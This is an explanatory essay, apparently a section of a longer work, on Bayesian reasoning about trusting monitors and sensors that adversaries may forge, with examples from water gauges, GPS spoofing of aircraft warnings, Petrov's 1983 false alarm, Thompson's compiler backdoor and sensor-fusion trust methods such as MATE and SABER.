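A utility that can afford only one improvement should usually protect the gauge from compromise. A new gauge that misses 1 hazard in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 raises the factor from 90 to 98. Keeping the old gauge and reducing the chance of compromise to 1 in 10,000 raises the factor to 900.

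In the last row, unlike in the others, the adversary is more likely to be present on a dangerous night than on a quiet one, because the adversary causes the overflow and forges the reading to hide it. If the tank is in danger on 1 night in 1,000, an attack on only 1 night in 11,000 is enough to lower the factor to 11. Adding a second gauge leaves the factor at 11 if the adversary forges both readings. If every hazard came with a forged reading, the factor would be about 1 and the reading would be worthless, which is the conclusion of the forgery argument.

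### When agreement is suspicious

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found a similar limit in police identity parades (*Too good to be true*, 2016). In experiments, witnesses picked out the culprit about 52% of the time. The researchers estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1 parade in 100 is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not.

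If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further witnesses lower it, to about 52% with thirteen, because long runs of agreement are more typical of a biased parade than of a fair one. The 1% chance of a biased parade is an assumption, and real parades can be slightly biased as well as fair or hopelessly biased, so the exact figures matter less than the early peak. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom every judge condemned.

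The same thing would happen to a tank with 100 gauges if an adversary compromised either all of them or none. Since each gauge gives a false alarm 1 time in 100, all 100 would show "all well" on only 37% of safe nights. Unanimous "all well" readings therefore favor safety by a factor of about 37, less than the 98 from two gauges. An adversary who knows this can forge an occasional false alarm to make the readings look more natural.

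### Unknown probabilities

The 1 in 100 figure in these examples is invented, and nobody has good figures for the real chance that an adversary controls a given gauge. The calculation may therefore seem like a guess made to look precise.

An operator who is unsure how reliable a gauge is can average over a range of possible error rates, as *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) does for witnesses of unknown reliability. For one gauge, only the average matters. An operator who considers every chance of compromise from 0 to 2% equally likely gets the same factor of 90 as one who is sure the chance is 1%.

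With two gauges, the average chance of compromise is no longer enough to determine how much to trust the readings. Suppose the operator thinks the utility's network is probably secure, in which case nobody can compromise either gauge, but sees a 10% chance that it is weak. If it is weak, each gauge independently has a 10% chance of being under an adversary's control. The average for each gauge is still 1%, but the factor for two readings of "all well" falls from 8,100 to about 960. Uncertainty about the network's security acts like a common cause, because a weak network would expose both gauges.

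Worst-case reasoning doesn't require guessing the adversary's intentions. Gunn and colleagues apply it to a problem in cryptography, where a computer has to check that a large number is prime and an adversary may have supplied the number. They assume that the number isn't prime and calculate its chance of passing the check. The proportion of numbers of that size that are prime is irrelevant, because an adversary wouldn't have chosen the number at random.

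Each round of a common primality test passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of accepting one to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a memory error that flips one bit of the test program could make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Error-correcting memory reduces the chance of such a failure, but extra rounds do not.

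This reasoning works for the prime test because mathematics limits what the adversary can get past the test. An operator who applied the same reasoning to an unprotected gauge would have to assume that the reading is forged, and so ignore it every night. That would be safe, but the money spent on the gauge would be wasted.

Game theory offers a way to estimate the probability from the adversary's incentives. Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu (2015), in *Flip the Cloud*, consider a device, such as a self-driving car, that takes commands from a distant cloud service. An attacker can secretly take over the service at some cost, and the defender can pay to take it back without knowing whether anyone has broken in. If both act at regular intervals and the defender acts at least as often, the attacker is in control for a share of the time equal to

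p = f_A / 2f_D

where f_A and f_D are the numbers of moves each makes per year. Suppose the defender resets the system every week and the attacker breaks in once every 50 weeks. Each break-in lasts half a week on average, so p is 1%.

How often each side acts depends on what control costs and what it is worth. When acting is cheaper for the defender, relative to the value of control, the model gives

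p = ½ × (c_D/v_D) ÷ (c_A/v_A)

where c is the cost of a move and v is the value of being in control. If a reset costs the defender 1% of what control is worth and a break-in costs the attacker 50%, p is again 1%.

Control is worth little to an attacker if the device ignores the attacker's commands. Pawlick and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium between the device's trust and the two sides' efforts. In their example, a car classes a command as high-risk if it differs too much from the steering its own controller would choose. The car trusts all commands when p is low, but only low-risk ones when p is higher.

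This selective distrust can make break-ins rarer. In *iSTRICT* (2018), a related model with several cloud services, low-risk commands are worth more to defenders than to attackers, so attackers have less reason to try to take control once devices accept only low-risk commands. *Zero Trust for Cyber Resilience* (2023) uses the same kind of contest to set a device's initial trust in a signal at 1 − p.

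Game-theoretic models still require guesses about the attacker's costs and gains. A utility may know what its own resets cost, but it has to estimate what a break-in costs a foreign intelligence service and how much that service would value an overflow. The student who stopped four trains in Taiwan probably didn't calculate the cost or the value of the attack. The models are most useful for showing whether p rises or falls when the defender changes something, such as the interval between resets.

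### From belief to shutdown

Suppose shutting the waterworks down for the night costs 50,000 and an overflow costs 5 million. If the chance of an overflow is p, keeping the waterworks running costs 5 million × p on average. This equals the cost of a shutdown when p is 1%, so the operator should shut down only if p is above 1%.

On a night when the chance of an overflow is 20% before anyone looks at the gauge, the right response to "all well" depends on how far the operator trusts it:

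| Operator's view of the gauge | Factor | Chance of overflow after "all well" | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge it | 990 | 0.025% | Keep running |
| 1% chance of compromise | 90 | 0.28% | Keep running |
| 1 hazard in 11 is an attack with forged readings | 11 | 2.3% | Shut down |

The rule also makes it less important to know the exact probabilities. On this night, "all well" justifies running only if its factor is at least 25, which means that no more than about 1 hazard in 26 can be a forged attack. The operator only needs to know whether the true share is above or below that threshold. Sometimes even that will be unclear, and then the two actions are about equally good as far as anyone can tell.

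If a single overflow would bankrupt a utility, the utility should shut down earlier than it would if it considered only the average cost. The rule also assumes that shutting down prevents the overflow and that the only options are to keep running or stop.

A third option, sending someone to look into the tank, is often better because the adversary can't falsify what that person sees. If the inspection costs 500 and reveals the true level in time to act, it is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of an overflow is between about 0.01% and 99%.

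### Attacks that exploit distrust

Lowering the threshold for a shutdown protects against a forged "all well" reading, but it gives the adversary another way to cause damage. Suppose the chance of a hazard on an ordinary night is 1 in 1,000. An alarm from an uncompromised gauge raises it to about 9%, so the operator shuts down. This happens about four times a year and costs about 200,000.

An adversary who can forge alarms on 1 night in 10 raises the number of alarms to about 40 a year. If the operator keeps shutting down for each one, the yearly cost rises to 2 million, even though no water has spilled. But the chance that a given alarm is real has fallen to 0.9%, so under the shutdown rule the operator should now ignore it. If the operator does, real overflows happen about once in three years, at an average cost of 1.8 million a year.

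Ignoring these alarms is therefore reasonable given the numbers. The calculation holds only while the adversary does nothing but forge alarms. Once the operator stops reacting, the adversary can cause a real overflow, and the operator will ignore the true alarm too.

Sending a person to check each of the 40 alarms would cost 20,000 a year. But in the crude attack on the tank, an alarm at 2.4 m leaves only 10 minutes to respond, so that person has to be on site already.

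Pilots also have to decide how far to trust warnings that may be based on false data. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares its position with a stored map of the ground and tells the crew to pull up if they are too low. According to the *Safety Risk Assessment* by IATA, the airlines' trade association, these systems depend on satellite navigation. In March 2024, an American Airlines captain heard "pull up!" while flying over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any mountain. According to *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024), militaries transmit false satellite signals to ward off drones and missiles, and hundreds of airline flights a day encounter these signals.

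Spoofing can make terrain warnings lose their value even when it isn't aimed at airlines. A presentation published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, gives the findings of a 2024 workgroup on spoofing. The workgroup ranked the degraded terrain warnings as its greatest safety concern and called the number of false alerts "astounding". It feared that future accidents would undo decades of progress in preventing crashes where an aircraft under full control flies into the ground.

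False warnings also lead people to switch off the protection. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to turn off the part of the system that looks ahead for terrain at cruising altitude, if their procedures allow it. That is reasonable at 32,000 feet, where a collision with the ground is practically impossible and almost any warning must be false. But according to the ICAO presentation, the system doesn't work properly after spoofing even when the true signal returns, so a crew may later descend towards mountains with a warning system they have just learned to disbelieve.

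Taking the warnings seriously is expensive too. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025) describes a case from August 2025 in which an aircraft stayed on the ground for a week after a false terrain warning. The foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation, blames GPS interference.

An adversary may be able to create distrust without breaking into anything. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have disrupted Israel's air raid sirens during missile attacks. Nobody has independently verified the claim. In an SC Media commentary, an executive of the security company Claroty argues that the belief that someone has tampered with the sirens could by itself make civilians doubt a real warning. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, and the commentary offers no evidence that anyone ignored a siren. The mechanism is still plausible, because people's reaction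 to a warning depends on how likely they think it is to be forged, and a boast can make forgery seem more likely.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he judged this one to be false.

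Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Starting a nuclear war with five missiles seemed odd to him. The satellite system was new, and he didn't entirely trust it. Minutes later, ground radars still showed nothing. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

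His reasons fit Bayes' rule well, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of looking like five missiles, and the new system produced a false report of this kind on 1 night in 1,000. The report then raises the chance of an attack tenfold, to only about 1 in 1,000. If the radars would have confirmed a real attack nine times out of ten, the lack of confirmation lowers the chance back to about 1 in 10,000.

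A needless shutdown at the waterworks wastes 50,000, whereas a needless counterstrike would probably have started a nuclear war. Under a rule that weighs the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of ignoring a real one, the chance that such an alarm is real must therefore be far above 1% before anyone acts on it.

Treating a small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm works better against faults than against an adversary. If Soviet officers were known to dismiss small attacks, an enemy could have begun with a small one aimed at the command centres. The lack of radar detections was better evidence, because the radars used a different physical principle from the satellites and an enemy would have had to deceive them separately. Petrov was right, but one correct judgement doesn't show how often officers in his position would be right using similar reasoning.

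### Checks that rely on other checks

Petrov doubted the satellites partly because he trusted the radars. The tank's operator might trust the gauge because it agrees with the flow meters, and trust the flow meters because a technician calibrated them against a reference instrument. The technician trusted that instrument because a laboratory had certified it. Each check needs further evidence, so the chain could go on for ever.

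The operator needs some outside reason to believe the gauge, the meters and the certificate, even when they support one another. An adversary who controls them all can make them agree, as with the false flows in the branching water main, so their agreement alone can't end the chain.

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that uses a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the code a computer runs. The compiler secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords.

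An inspector who read the compiler's source code would find that trick, so Thompson added another. The compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source code and inserts both tricks into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the compromised compiler gets another compromised compiler, and an inspector who reads every line of that source finds nothing wrong.

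Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow this advice literally, because even a person who wrote all their own software would need a processor that somebody else had made. Thompson also warned that the same trick is harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into the hardware.

David A. Wheeler later described a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If compilation always gives the same output for the same input, and neither compiler has been tampered with, the final program matches the suspect compiler exactly. A match is strong evidence that the suspect compiler is clean, though the inspector still has to trust the second compiler to some extent. To defeat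 the test, an adversary would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way.

### Where to stop checking

Designers have tried three ways to end the chain: relying on a small component they trust for other reasons, combining several independent sources, and adjusting their trust in each source as its track record grows.

The trusted computing base is the component on which everything else in a system depends. Security engineers try to keep it small because it is easier to inspect a few hundred lines of code or a sealed level switch than a whole control system. The name can mislead, because "trusted" may mean only that the system fails if the component does.

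In *Attributes and Dimensions of Trust in Secure Systems*, Bradbury, Prince and colleagues (2022) distinguish how well someone expects a component to perform from how uncertain that expectation is, and compare the two to the mean and variance of a statistical distribution. An operator may expect a switch to work well after two clean inspections, but would be more certain after two hundred. Bradbury and colleagues also advise against calling a whole system trusted because of a few features. For example, a controller may have proved its identity even though no one has checked its data.

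Using independent sources keeps a monitor from relying on a single component, and in the earlier table it raised the factor from 90 to 8,100. But the operator needs reason to believe the sources are independent, since the factor is only 98 if the same adversary always controls both gauges. Physical evidence can help, for example on a wireless network, where one device may pose as many. Gil and colleagues describe research that detects this by measuring the direction each radio signal comes from, since forty messages from one direction probably don't come from forty separate stations.

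The third approach starts with no firm opinion about a source and learns from experience. Biba's rule assigns each source a fixed level of integrity, whereas this approach lets trust rise and fall. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, applied it to cars and roadside sensors that report the objects they detect to a central computer. The program estimates which objects each sensor should have been able to see, then compares its reports with the combined picture. In simplified form, its trust in a sensor is

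trust = α / (α + β)

where α counts reports that the combined picture confirms and β counts reports that contradict it. Reports from trusted sources carry more weight in forming that picture. Contradictions can count for more than confirmations, so that a sensor gains trust slowly and loses it fast.

Suppose a monitor's trust in a sensor is α/(α + β), where α counts confirmed reports, β counts contradicted ones, and both start at 1. After 18 confirmed reports, trust is 19/20, or 95%. If a contradiction counts five times as much as a confirmation, a single one reduces trust to 19/25, or 76%, and the sensor needs 35 more confirmed reports to get back to 90%. Trust can also drift back towards its starting value between reports, because an old record is weak evidence about a sensor that someone may have compromised since.

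In a simulated city, an adversary made one of four sensors report objects that didn't exist. Hallyburton and Pajic's method removed 94% of the resulting error in the combined picture, and 76% when two of the four sensors were compromised. They acknowledge that several attackers who send the same false data are harder to catch, and that the method can't judge an object that only one sensor covers. They also assume that the central computer isn't compromised, which the method doesn't check.

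An adversary can also use a good record to hide a lie. For example, it can report a hundred parked cars correctly and leave out the one car approaching a junction. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER to prevent this. When a sensor keeps contradicting the others about one object, SABER opens a separate trust score for that sensor and that object. The lowest such score limits the sensor's overall trust, so true reports about other objects can't make up for the lie.

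They compared the two methods on simulated traffic, with one lie lasting ten frames:

| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest sensors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object left out | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Real object left out | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| False object added | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| False object added | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE caught slightly more of the omissions but made four times as many false accusations. When attackers added objects, it flagged them hardly more often than honest sensors. SABER's designers ran this comparison and chose the thresholds, so an independent test might show a smaller gap.

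SABER normally excludes a sensor's own reports from the evidence it uses to judge that sensor. In an experiment that included those reports and left the alarm threshold unchanged, detection of false objects fell from 100% to zero. Changing the threshold recovered much of the detection but led to more false accusations.

SABER still needs time and more than one uncompromised sensor to work reliably. A false reading that lasts one or two frames may be over before the program reacts, and an attacker can move from one object to another before evidence builds up. With only one uncompromised sensor present, the program may be unable to tell which of two conflicting reports is true, just as an operator can't choose between two gauges that read 1.50 and 2.50 m. More generally, a source's record covers only its past behavior. A gauge that has been accurate for ten years is unlikely to be faulty, but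 its record is little evidence that an attacker won't tamper with it tonight.

In "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it is reliable. This account suits the point where a monitor stops checking its inputs. A climber who trusts a rope puts weight on it and thinks about the next hold. Trust in this sense is different from confidence that the rope will hold, because a nervous climber may be 99.9% sure of the rope and still think about it constantly.

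Nguyen accepts that this attitude leaves people vulnerable, and trust-based attacks exploit that vulnerability. But people and programs have limited time, and a monitor that constantly questioned every input would have no time to run the plant. Bayes' rule can help decide what to leave unquestioned and for how long, but something must always be left unquestioned because every calculation takes some numbers for granted.

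The operator can rely on the tank's gauge without checking it during a shift if someone measures the level by hand at the end of the shift and an overflow pipe protects against attacks too fast for that check to catch.
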